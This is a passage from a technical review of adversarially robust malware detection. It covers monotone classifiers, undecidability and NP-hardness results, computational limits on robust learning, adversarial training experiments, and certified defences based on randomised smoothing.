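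In the first two-feature example, with 100 programs of each class, the minimum cut misses 20 malicious programs and flags 10 legitimate ones. These 30 errors equal the 30 pairs found earlier by matching malware with legitimate software, because the maximum flow through a network always equals its minimum cut. With many features and only a sample of programs, however, the cut can generalise very badly, as Krishnaswamy and colleagues warn. It also does not classify some feature combinations that are missing from the sample.

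The argument about cores fails if an attacker cannot always follow one allowed change with another. Suppose an attacker can make only one edit, which turns malicious program A into B or turns B into legitimate program C, and that B exists only as an altered version of A. Flagging A and B gives perfect accuracy with or without an attack. But this rule is not closed, because one edit turns B into C, which it does not flag. Any closed rule that flags A must also flag C. When the attacker has a limited number of edits, robustness can therefore require giving up less accuracy than the closed-rule formula implies. The same may be true if each addition looks plausible but a hundred together do not.

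The matching calculation still works in such cases, as long as attackers alter only malware. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) studies a broader version of the applicants' problem and proves that finding the best rule can be computationally hard when rules have no truthful equivalents.

### Where monotone detection came from

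The idea of using monotone classifiers in this way predates the ordering of programs. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) observed that many changes are easy in one direction and hard in the other. They sorted yes-or-no features into those that attackers cannot easily change, those that attackers can easily switch on but not off, those that attackers can easily switch off but not on, and those that attackers can set at will. They dropped the last group, which included network addresses and file header metadata, and kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector.

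Incer and colleagues also combined features that attackers can exchange for one another. A program can import a function when it is built or load it while running, so they recorded both in one feature. They did the same for packers, tools that hide a program's contents, because an attacker can easily switch packers. They reversed the feature for signatures from trusted companies, setting it to 1 when the signature is absent, so that removing a signature raises suspicion. The resulting detector caught less unaltered malware than an ordinary one, a loss they call the "cost of security".

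Other groups built monotone detectors with neural networks. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) forbids negative weights, so added content cannot lower a program's malware score. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with the same restriction, then relaxes it to recover accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone models to logs of running programs, where a new line cannot lower the suspicion score.

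The guarantee holds only if every step from the file to the verdict preserves the ordering. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that attackers could append content to evade a non-negative version of MalConv, which its designers had expected to be immune. Mal2GCN consists of two networks in sequence, and restricting the weights of only one did not make it fully robust.

Herzog and colleagues restrict only part of the network in their Android detector. The detector converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the highest number in each position across the features, and combines these maxima using non-negative weights. Adding features can raise a maximum but never lower it. In an ordinary network that sums its inputs, negative numbers from benign-looking features can cancel the evidence of malice.

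Monotone detectors lose accuracy because evidence of legitimacy cannot lower an app's score. If a legitimate app has all the features of a malicious one, it must score at least as high. According to Herzog and colleagues, this conflict affects 32 percent of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14 percent when it uses 100,000, and 3 percent when it uses them all. Richer features can therefore remove much of the conflict. The 3 percent figure may be too favourable, though, because the full feature set includes web addresses and component names. A name that occurs in only one malicious app separates that app from all legitimate ones without helping to detect new malware.

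### Properties that hold for every input

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, treat monotonicity as one of several properties that a security classifier could satisfy for every possible input. Such a property also covers malware that nobody has seen yet, whereas most certificates cover only individual test inputs. Chen and colleagues train a set of logical rules, use a solver to search for any pair of inputs that violates the property, retrain the rules to exclude that pair, and repeat until no violation remains. The method can fail to produce a classifier, but any classifier it produces has the property. They tested it on web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency and on Twitter spam, not on malware files.

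Chen and colleagues consider monotonicity alone too narrow, because attackers can replace some features with any value they like, and a closed rule must ignore such features. Chen and colleagues' "high confidence" property is less strict. No change to the easily altered features may reverse a malicious verdict given with, say, at least 98 percent confidence, but these features can still decide doubtful cases. Everything flagged with high confidence then belongs to the core of the classifier, at least for changes to those features, while some of the less confident flags may catch only undisguised malware.

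### An incomplete list of changes

The main objection to this approach is that the guarantee covers only the changes on the list. Li and colleagues conclude from their survey that an effective defence often requires knowing which manipulations the attacker can make, which they see as one reason good defences are hard to design. If the attacker in the first two-feature example also finds a way to remove s, a change the list omits, all malware escapes the rule based on s, and the rule's robust accuracy falls from 85 to 45 percent.

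Lists of what an attacker can change do have gaps in practice. Herzog and colleagues prove their guarantee only for added features, though they acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers cannot get malware signed by a trusted company, but Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates. This does not quite refute Incer and colleagues, who trusted only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data. But it shows that attackers may later forge a feature that once looked unforgeable. Microsoft's monotone models, which have run alongside its ordinary ones since late 2018, ignore certificates.

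Gimenez and colleagues accept that their detector with hand-picked features is certifiably robust only if defenders correctly update the risk analysis as attackers gain new capabilities. Incer and colleagues have the more modest aim of making evasion too expensive to be profitable. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) gives some theoretical support for tolerating small errors in the list. It proves that slight differences between the assumed and actual manipulations have only a limited effect on a learner's performance. However, a single missing transformation may be a large difference if most malware can use it.

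Defenders cannot solve the problem by listing every change they can imagine. Each addition leaves the same number of closed rules or fewer, so the best robust accuracy stays the same or falls. If the defender in the two-feature example wrongly assumed that attackers could remove s, no closed rule would be more than 50 percent accurate. The defender would lose 35 percentage points of accuracy to stop an attack that nobody can carry out.

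## Limits set by computation and undecidability

A defender with a complete list of permitted changes would still have to compute the right verdict on each program. Some computer scientists argue that computation limits malware detection, whatever the mix of malware and legitimate software. Such a limit would differ from a trade-off because it could lower clean and robust accuracy together.

### A program that contradicts its detector

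The classic argument comes from Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. He proved that no detector can separate viruses from all other programs without error.

Suppose that a detector D accepts any program, always finishes and always gives the right answer. Then there could be a program C that runs D on C's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts:

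- If D reports that C is a virus, C infects nothing. C is then not a virus, so D is wrong.
- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects other programs. C is then a virus, so D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, so no such detector exists. Keeping D secret would not help, because the proof requires only that C be a possible program.

Cohen extended the argument to detectors that watch what a program does. By his definition, even a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, and whether it does so depends on its input. A detector would therefore have to recognise the inputs that make a program act as a virus by their appearance, which is the original problem.

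The contradiction applies to one detector at a time. A developer can extend D to recognise C, but another program will then contradict the extended detector. Cohen concluded that for every virus there is a scheme that can detect it, but that no scheme can detect them all. Spinellis (2003) notes in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* that Chess and White later went further, describing a type of virus that no error-free algorithm can detect.

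### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends Cohen's conclusion far beyond viruses. It covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a password that it receives. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide it correctly for every program.

The theorem does not apply to properties of a file's form, such as whether it has five sections or imports a certain function. An algorithm can easily decide these properties, and static classifiers rely on them. But no computable test of a file's form can correctly decide a property of behaviour for every program.

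According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that static analysis can enforce exactly those policies that an algorithm can decide. A defender who wants a static guarantee must therefore replace "malicious" with something decidable. Cohen had already suggested defining suspicious use in a way that is easy to compute, and accepting that the definition would flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses.

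Whether a program is malicious also depends on more than what it computes. Cohen describes a virus that compresses other programs to save disk space, but only after asking the user's permission. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which concerns filters for language models, warns that Rice's theorem cannot be applied until someone specifies the property and the class of computations.

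### High accuracy despite undecidability

Undecidability rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It does not limit accuracy on the programs people encounter, because the programs a detector gets wrong may be very rare. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that a filter must make infinitely many errors, but notes that this implies no minimum average error. Evans (2017) likewise says in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility of perfect detection does not make the task hopeless.

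Undecidability does not create a trade-off either, as the following construction shows. It assumes that every program is either malicious or legitimate, that permitted changes keep malware malicious, and that attackers alter only malware. The classifier uses a table of correct verdicts for every possible program up to a length L, which at most 1 percent of programs exceed, and flags everything longer.

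This rule's only errors are false alarms on long legitimate programs, so its clean accuracy is at least 99 percent. Its robust accuracy is the same, because an altered malicious program is either in the table as malware or longer than L, and the rule flags it in both cases. A larger L brings both figures as close to 100 percent as the designer likes.

No general method can fill in tables that list the correct verdict for every program up to a given size. Each finished table would be finite, so a simple program could look up verdicts in it, but a table for programs of up to 1,000 bytes would need about 10^2408 entries. The important question for real detectors is therefore how much computation a good verdict takes.

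A detector that accepts false alarms can catch all malware by passing only the programs it can prove harmless and flagging the rest. Its usefulness then depends on how many legitimate programs it flags, which the theorems do not determine.

Saad, Briguglio and Elmiligi (2019), in *The Curious Case of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, infer too much from these proofs. They cite Cohen's result and then call the high accuracy that vendors and researchers report "questionable". A detector can be 99 percent accurate on a test collection without contradicting Cohen. They also cite Chess and White as proving that a detector without false positives is impossible, but a detector that flags nothing produces no false positives. The result can hold only for detectors that must also catch the virus in question. Their better reason for doubt is that detectors perform worse in production than in published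 tests.

### Viruses of bounded length

When programs have a limited length, the correct verdict may be computable in principle but take too long in practice. Spinellis proves that recognising every mutated form of one known virus of bounded length is an NP-complete problem. No algorithm can solve every case of it in polynomial time unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

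The proof builds an imaginary virus around a formula with N variables. Each generation of the virus tests one assignment of true and false to the variables, and a marker records whether any assignment so far has satisfied the formula. The virus reaches its final form after 2^N generations, when it has tested every assignment. The final form with a positive marker is a descendant of the original virus exactly when the formula has a solution. A detector that could quickly recognise descendants would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

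The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" has four combinations of true and false values, and the marker turns positive at the third, where x₀ is false and x₁ is true. A formula with 50 variables would have about 10^15 combinations.

The difficulty disappears if the detector may raise a few false alarms. Spinellis points out that it could flag every program with the virus's structure, whatever its marker and counter, in time proportional to the program's length. The false alarms would be programs with this structure that the virus could never produce, and legitimate software rarely resembles them. Spinellis leaves open whether viruses might eventually mutate so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match many legitimate files.

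### Values that static analysis cannot recover

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) shows that malware can hide values it needs, such as the locations of its own code and data, by computing them in a way that makes it NP-hard for static analysis to recover them exactly.

Moser and colleagues disguised three known worms using a method with an NP-hardness guarantee, then tested several detectors on them. Two of four commercial scanners missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A research detector that looks for malicious behaviour in the code rather than fixed byte patterns also missed all three. The researchers report that a simpler disguise, without the guarantee, was enough to defeat the detectors of the time. The experiment therefore exposes weaknesses in those detectors but does not test the computational limit.

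NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It implies that no fast algorithm can recover every hidden value unless P = NP, but a detector may still recover many of them, or classify the program correctly without them.

Moser and colleagues recommend running suspicious programs, because most obfuscation stops working once the code executes. A static detector could instead flag signs of obfuscation, but this would cause false alarms, since legitimate developers also obfuscate their code to protect intellectual property.

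### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

Limits on computation can also keep a learner from finding a robust classifier. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, construct a task on which a simple linear rule is accurate and easy to learn. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner with unlimited time could find it from a moderate number of examples. But finding it takes exponentially many steps in the statistical query model, where a learner sees approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most standard learning algorithms fit this model, though some, such as nearest-neighbour methods, do not.

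In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replace the restriction on the learner with a cryptographic assumption. One class in their task consists of random bit strings, and the other consists of strings from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. But anyone with the generator's secret key, the two prime factors of a large number, can recognise its output. The inputs also include an extra feature that reveals the label.

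On unaltered data, a learner only has to read the extra feature. If an attacker changes that feature, the learner has to recognise the generator's output without the key. A polynomial-time learner that did noticeably better than guessing on every such task would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is standard in cryptography. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key, so the difficulty is not a lack of data.

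In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out that, even with the key, the known robust classifier for this construction is fast only if the attacker alters a small, fixed number of bits. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that changes can be undone. In their version, a fast robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits but is still infeasible to learn. They assume only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

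They also prove a converse, that any task with a fast robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, in their strict sense, yields a one-way function. They would be surprised if natural tasks such as image recognition contained hidden cryptography, so they think learners can probably find the robust classifiers for such tasks. This argument is less reassuring for malware, because its designers can put cryptography into it on purpose. Some viruses already encrypt their own code, as Spinellis notes. Encryption alone does not make the learning problem hard, though, since a detector may have other evidence.

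### Hardness with yes-or-no features

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler proof for yes-or-no features. The attacker may reverse any k features, where k is at least 1. The proof starts with any rule c that is infeasible to learn from typical examples, copies each feature 2k + 1 times, and adds a final feature equal to the correct label.

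Reading the final feature gives perfect clean accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, which takes a majority vote among the copies of each original feature and applies c to the results. With k = 1, for example, each feature has three copies, so reversing one leaves the other two in the majority.

But learning a robust classifier is infeasible. The attacker can always set the final feature to 0, so a robust classifier must still be right when that feature carries no information. An efficient robust learner would therefore learn to predict c from the original features, which contradicts the starting assumption.

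This result concerns yes-or-no features, which are common in malware, so it is closer to malware than theorems about images are. The proof works whether robustness means giving an altered input the original input's label or the altered input's own true label. The choice between those definitions undermined the concentration results for malware.

The match is still imperfect. Gourdeau and colleagues' attacker can reverse features in either direction, whereas adding features to a program is generally easier than removing them. Their robust classifier also relies on a majority vote over copies of a feature that the attacker has to alter one by one. If a single edit to a program changed all the copies, the vote would offer no protection.

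Another of their theorems concerns rules that flag an input only if it has every feature on some list. If the n features are independent and each is present half the time, no learner can robustly learn these rules from polynomially many examples once the attacker can flip well over log n features. Even for Drebin's large feature set, the base-2 logarithm of n is only about 20. However, the theorem limits learning from data, not computation, and its errors are defined by the altered input's own label, not the original's. Its assumption that each feature is present half the time also doesn't hold for Drebin, where most features are absent from most apps.

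### When data suffice but computation does not

Recent work suggests that computation is a more important obstacle than data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that, for any set of permitted changes, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. This removes the exponential growth from Montasser and colleagues' earlier bound on the number of examples.

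Their learner trains many robust classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and combines their predictions. The exact version uses every possible selection, so it needs 2^m training runs for m examples. Sampling the selections takes far fewer runs, but the number still grows with the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than the ordinary VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri report a proof by Montasser that, for some families of classifiers, a learner that can use robust training only as a black box needs about that many runs, however much data it has. Each run must also find the classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on its examples, which may be infeasible.

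*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses NP-hardness, rather than the stronger assumptions of cryptography, to derive limits on learners that must be efficient in both time and data. Such hardness results still concern worst cases, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that hardness over arbitrary distributions is no substitute for studying natural data.

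Even measuring robust accuracy can be impossible. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) notes that an algorithm can always check whether a computable classifier labels an example correctly, but cannot always check whether it stays correct under every permitted change. If attackers can add unlimited content to a program, a search may find a version that evades detection, but it can never confirm that none exists. A closed rule does not need this search if its design guarantees that flagged programs stay flagged after such additions.

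Attackers face computational limits too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks in which many inputs have small harmful changes that attackers with limited computing power can rarely find. Robust accuracy counts every permitted change, including any that no attacker could find, so it can understate how well a detector would do against real attackers.

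### A trade-off among feasible classifiers

For some tasks, robust classifiers exist but are infeasible to run, even for a designer who knows everything about the task. Nakkiran's example with the complicated function is one such task, and Degwekar and colleagues prove that such tasks exist if some functions are too hard for fast algorithms to predict on typical inputs.

The same could happen with malware. Suppose there are 100 malicious and 100 legitimate programs. Five of the malicious programs and ten of the legitimate ones are so obfuscated that no feasible detector can tell which are malicious. A feasible detector classifies all the others correctly. Attackers can obfuscate any malware in the same way. With unlimited computation, a detector could classify the obfuscated programs correctly too.

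| Detector | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 100% | 100% |
| Feasible, passes obfuscated programs | 97.5% | 50% |
| Feasible, flags obfuscated programs | 95% | 95% |

Classifiers that are feasible to run can face a trade-off even when an infeasible one would avoid it. In this example, an infeasible classifier is perfect on both clean and robust accuracy, but among feasible classifiers, maximizing robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The trade-off would disappear if some feasible method, such as running the programs in a sandbox, could separate the obfuscated malware from the obfuscated legitimate software.

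## Accuracy lost by hardened malware detectors in experiments

Researchers have hardened many malware detectors and measured how their performance on unaltered programs changed. Some detectors performed as well as before, while for others the share of malware missed rose by over 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers hardened the detectors and which attacks they then tried.

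Testers can try only some of the permitted changes to each program, so an attack experiment gives an upper bound on a detector's robust accuracy, apart from sampling error. A better attack may reduce that bound. A valid certificate gives a lower bound, but only for the changes it covers.

### Adversarial training on Android malware

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors for *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025). They compared linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks on two sets of yes-or-no features. DREBIN is large and sparse, meaning most entries are 0 for any one app, while RAMDA is smaller and denser.

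Some of their detectors trained on altered feature vectors that may not correspond to any working app. Others trained on realistic changes, which are changes an attacker could make to an app. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps, in percent. Each range covers two or more training methods or settings.

| Model and features | Before hardening | After training on unrestricted changes | After training on realistic changes |
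|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 88.8–89.7 | 89.1–90.4 |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 78.9–82.0 | 82.1–83.6 |
| Linear, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6–82.5 | 85.1–85.5 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.3–81.7 | 82.3–82.6 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8–75.4 | 77.5–78.6 |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.0–54.6 | 70.9–71.2 |

The neural networks lost at most 1.5 points, while the linear classifier lost up to 13.5 points with DREBIN features and 20 with RAMDA features. Nearly all the large losses came from training on examples with unrestricted changes. Bostani and colleagues suggest that such examples force a model to defend regions that no altered app can reach, which distorts the boundary between the classes. If so, part of the loss comes from assuming too powerful an attacker.

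Training on realistic changes preserved accuracy but often gave little robustness. Bostani and colleagues attacked 1,000 malicious apps with two realistic attacks, one that assumes full knowledge of the detector and one that assumes none. A neural network that used DREBIN features and was trained on the full-knowledge attack resisted that attack 63.6 percent of the time, but resisted the no-knowledge attack only 0.3 percent of the time. The network with the highest F1 score in their table, 90.4, was trained on the no-knowledge attack. It resisted that attack 17.7 percent of the time and never resisted the full-knowledge attack.

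The linear classifiers with DREBIN features show a clearer trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Those trained on realistic changes kept an F1 score of at least 85.1 but resisted at most 9.7 percent of either attack. Another, whose score fell to 72.6, resisted 46.1 and 49.0 percent. This fits Nakkiran's finding that linear classifiers can face a trade-off that other models avoid. A neural network trained on a milder kind of unrestricted change scored 89.0 and resisted 59.3 and 48.4 percent. This suggests that much of the linear classifier's accuracy loss came from the type of model, but the comparison is loose because the attacker could change 100 features against the linear classifier and only 50 against the network.

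The best result came from a neural network that used RAMDA features and was trained on the no-knowledge attack. It resisted 84.8 percent of that attack and 86.0 percent of the other attack. Its F1 score was 82.3, only half a point lower than before hardening. But an unhardened network scores about six points lower with RAMDA features than with DREBIN features. Comparing hardened and unhardened detectors with the same features therefore leaves out the accuracy lost by choosing features that are easier to defend.

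Robustness also failed to carry over between attacks on Windows malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a detector that turns each program's bytes into an image. After the detector was trained against edits to real programs, small changes to every pixel still evaded it every time. Training against pixel changes gave no consistent protection against program edits.

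The loss of accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on which malware they altered for training. Program edits evaded the original detector 13 percent of the time. Training on altered versions of recent malware reduced this to 5 percent and lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by at most four percentage points. When they also altered the older malware in the training data, evasion fell to 3 percent, but the detection rate for unaltered malware fell by 32 to 44 points. Most of that loss was avoidable, since altering only the recent malware gave nearly the same protection against this attack.

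The measured loss can also depend on the date of the test data. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowers a classifier's initial performance but mildly helps most classifiers as newer malware drifts away from the training data. Testing only on malware from the training period could therefore overstate how much accuracy a detector loses over its working life.

### Why unchanged accuracy does not refute a trade-off

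The neural network that resisted 63.6 percent of one attack and 0.3 percent of another was far from robust, so we can infer little from its unchanged F1 score about how much accuracy a robust detector would have to lose.

The first two-feature example shows how hardening can appear not to reduce accuracy. In that example, the Bayes rule's accuracy falls from 90 to 45 percent once attackers add the benign-looking content g. Suppose attackers can add g in two ways, one of which leaves a trace never found in legitimate software. A developer who trains on malware with this trace gets a detector that flags the trace and otherwise follows the Bayes rule.

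This detector still has 90 percent clean accuracy. It also has 90 percent accuracy against the attack used in training, because that attack leaves the trace in the malware it alters. But its accuracy falls to 45 percent when attackers add g without leaving the trace. The best robust rule scores 85 percent both on clean data and under attack, so robustness to attacks without the trace still requires giving up five points of clean accuracy. The developer saw no loss because the test included only an attack that the detector could resist without losing accuracy.

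A loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that malware classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness. The linear classifier's loss may occur only in linear classifiers, and the 44-point loss on Windows may occur only with one training recipe.

Small differences between hardened detectors may also be due to chance. Bostani and colleagues trained decision trees with RAMDA features against attackers who could change up to 50, 55 or 60 features. Robust accuracy against one realistic attack was 58.1, 18.8 and 49.2 percent respectively. They also report that a model's F1 score can vary between training runs with identical settings. The neural network's rise from 88.9 to 90.4 may therefore not be a real improvement.

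Their results also show that an attacker's strength depends on more than knowledge of the detector. Many hardened networks were less robust against the attacker with no knowledge than against the one with full knowledge. The two attackers could make different changes to an app, and in these cases the range of available changes mattered more than knowledge of the detector.

### Features and monotone models on Windows

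Gimenez and colleagues compared several ways of hardening Windows detectors. They trained on 12,000 legitimate programs and 12,000 malicious ones from 120 families, then tested on malware from the other 550 families in their collection, so their results measure how well detectors recognise unfamiliar malware.

They report detection as ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious program a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random guessing scores 50 percent. To measure robustness, they ran eight automated attacks on each of 200 malicious samples that the detector had correctly flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The last column gives the percentage of these samples for which every attack failed.

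| Features and protection | Model | ROC AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EMBER features | Neural network | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| All EMBER features | Random forest | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| All EMBER features | Boosted trees | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| All EMBER features | Monotone network | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| All EMBER features | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| 40 hand-picked features | Neural network | 89.9 | 100 |
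| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| 40 hand-picked features | Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| 40 hand-picked features | Monotone network | 69.0 | 100 |
| 40 hand-picked features | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| Automatically selected EMBER features | Random forest | 95.2 | 100 |
| Automatically selected EMBER features | Boosted trees | 93.8 | 100 |
| Automatically selected EMBER features | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7 | 100 |
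| EMBER, adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6 | about 95 |
| EMBER, adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.6 | about 95 |
| EMBER, adversarial training | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7 | about 95 |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5 | 100 |

Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees. The automatic feature selection compares programs before and after attacks and keeps only the features whose values no attack lowered.

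Adversarial training made the boosted trees about 20 points more robust without reducing their ROC AUC, and it raised the random forest's ROC AUC from 96.2 to 97.6 percent. With automatic selection, the random forest resisted every attack on the 200 samples and lost one point of ROC AUC. These gains suggest that the unprotected detectors could have gained some robustness without getting worse at detecting malware.

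When they used all EMBER features, monotone models did worse than ordinary ones on both detection and robustness. Attackers can lower the values of many EMBER features, so the monotone guarantee does not apply. With the hand-picked features, the guarantee holds for the assumed attacker, but making the boosted trees monotone lowered their ROC AUC from 92.3 to 76.2 percent. Their measured robustness rose from 99 to 100 percent, a difference of two samples.

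Sixteen points of ROC AUC is a lot to lose to stop two more samples. However, the guarantee covers every possible sequence of the assumed changes, whereas the 99 percent figure comes from testing eight attacks for a minute each. Nobody knows how many of the 200 samples would get past the ordinary trees if the attacker had better methods or more time. Part of the loss may come from using only 40 features, since Herzog and colleagues found that richer feature sets reduce the conflicts that make monotone models inaccurate.

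Gimenez and colleagues also tested the parts of ERDALT separately. Adding only its linear layer, which combines features before classification, raised the network's ROC AUC from 91.6 to 94.3 percent and its robustness from 82 to 91 percent. Making the rest of the network monotone then raised robustness to 96 percent but lowered ROC AUC to 93.0 percent. ERDALT kept many byte and string features that automatic selection discarded as fragile, because it could combine them into features whose values the attacks did not lower.

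The sample of 200 is too small to show small differences reliably. If the same attacks could evade a detector 1.5 percent of the time, about one test in 20 would show no evasion. The gap between 95.5 and 96 percent is a single sample. Because the testers attacked only malware that the detector had caught, a detector that catches very little malware could also score 100 percent. ROC AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure the attacked detector's clean accuracy.

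Each of the four defences was trained on 1,033 examples of altered malware. Gimenez and colleagues describe only one attack toolkit, so they probably tested the defences against the same kinds of attack used in training. Experiments by Bostani and colleagues suggest that robustness may be much lower against other kinds.

### Certificates from majority votes

Randomised smoothing can certify a verdict without checking every possible change to the input. The detector makes many copies of its input, each with random parts missing or altered, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. A limited change to the input can alter only a limited share of the votes, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

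Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, applied this idea to MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. They delete each byte of a file at random with a high probability p. Suppose an attacker overwrites, inserts or deletes r bytes in total. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes every trace of these edits, leaving a copy that the original file could equally have produced. The edits can therefore change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. If a share μ of the copies votes for the original verdict, that verdict is safe as long as

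μ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

With p = 0.995, a unanimous vote is safe against up to 138 edits. In practice, the detector can classify only a sample of the possible copies, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. Huang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two collections of Windows programs.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified edits, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
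| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

Certifying robustness to changes of 68 bytes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the Sleipnir2 dataset and by 12 points on VTFeed, so the loss depends heavily on the data. Larger certificates generally lowered accuracy more because they leave less of each file for the classifier to use.

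The certified edits are also small. Huang and colleagues note that editing 128 bytes is more than enough to break most matches with one widely used set of signature rules, but 137 bytes is only about 0.06 percent of a typical file in their test. Four of the six attacks they tried made edits too large for the certificate to cover. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes the same criticism.

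This method cannot certify robustness to large additions. To certify 10,000 edited bytes, it would have to keep only about one byte in 14,000, or about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte file. A classifier could hardly recognise malware from so little. So much must be removed partly because the certificate covers any edit to any bytes, including edits that would break the program. A method that covered only function-preserving changes might lose less accuracy.

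Huang and colleagues recover some of the loss by treating the two classes differently. Attackers have little reason to get legitimate software flagged, so the detector can require a smaller majority to label a file malicious than to label it benign. On Sleipnir2, this raised the median certificate for malware to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, avoid random sampling. They cut each file into windows of equal size, let MalConv classify each window separately and take a majority vote. If each window has w bytes, a continuous block of b altered bytes touches at most

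Δ = ⌈b/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈b/w⌉ is b/w rounded up. Each affected window can take a vote from one side and give it to the other, so a verdict is safe if its majority exceeds 2Δ votes. For example, with 20 windows of 100,000 bytes, a block of 100,000 bytes can touch two windows. A vote of 13 to 7 is then safe, but a vote of 12 to 8 is not.

Hardening the detector lowered its clean accuracy only from 98.61 to 98.18 percent, but even under the assumptions most favourable to the defender, it could certify a correct verdict on at most 53.97 percent of programs. A version of MalConv with non-negative weights, a monotone design, had a clean accuracy of 88.36 percent.

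Both certificates cover changes to the bytes of the program file, so they hold however those changes affect the features the network learns. The DRSM certificate covers only a single continuous block, but an attacker can edit several places at once. Inserting bytes in the middle of a file would also shift everything after them into different windows, which the formula for Δ does not account for. Huang and colleagues note that many published attacks go beyond this threat model.

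### A certificate for features only

The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, by Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, votes on altered feature vectors instead. To make each copy, it sets 20 percent of its groups of EMBER features to zero and adds random noise, with a standard deviation σ of 0.3, to 10 percent of the features in the remaining groups. From 50 votes, it calculates a cautious lower estimate q of the majority's true share, and certifies all feature vectors within the distance

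R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 90 of 100 copies agree, for example, q is about 0.78 and R is about 0.23. With 50 votes, even a unanimous result gives a radius of no more than about 0.3, and the radii that Giri and colleagues plot stay within 0.30.

Smoothing did not reduce the first detector's accuracy on unaltered programs, which was 99.75 percent without smoothing and 99.81 percent with it. A smoothed version of MalConv scored 98.33 percent, compared with 98.70 percent for the original.

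The certificate guarantees little about real programs, though. It concerns distances between feature vectors, and many EMBER features are counts. Unless the detector rescales its features, the certificate covers no change to any count, because even a change of 1, such as from adding one section, exceeds the certified radius.

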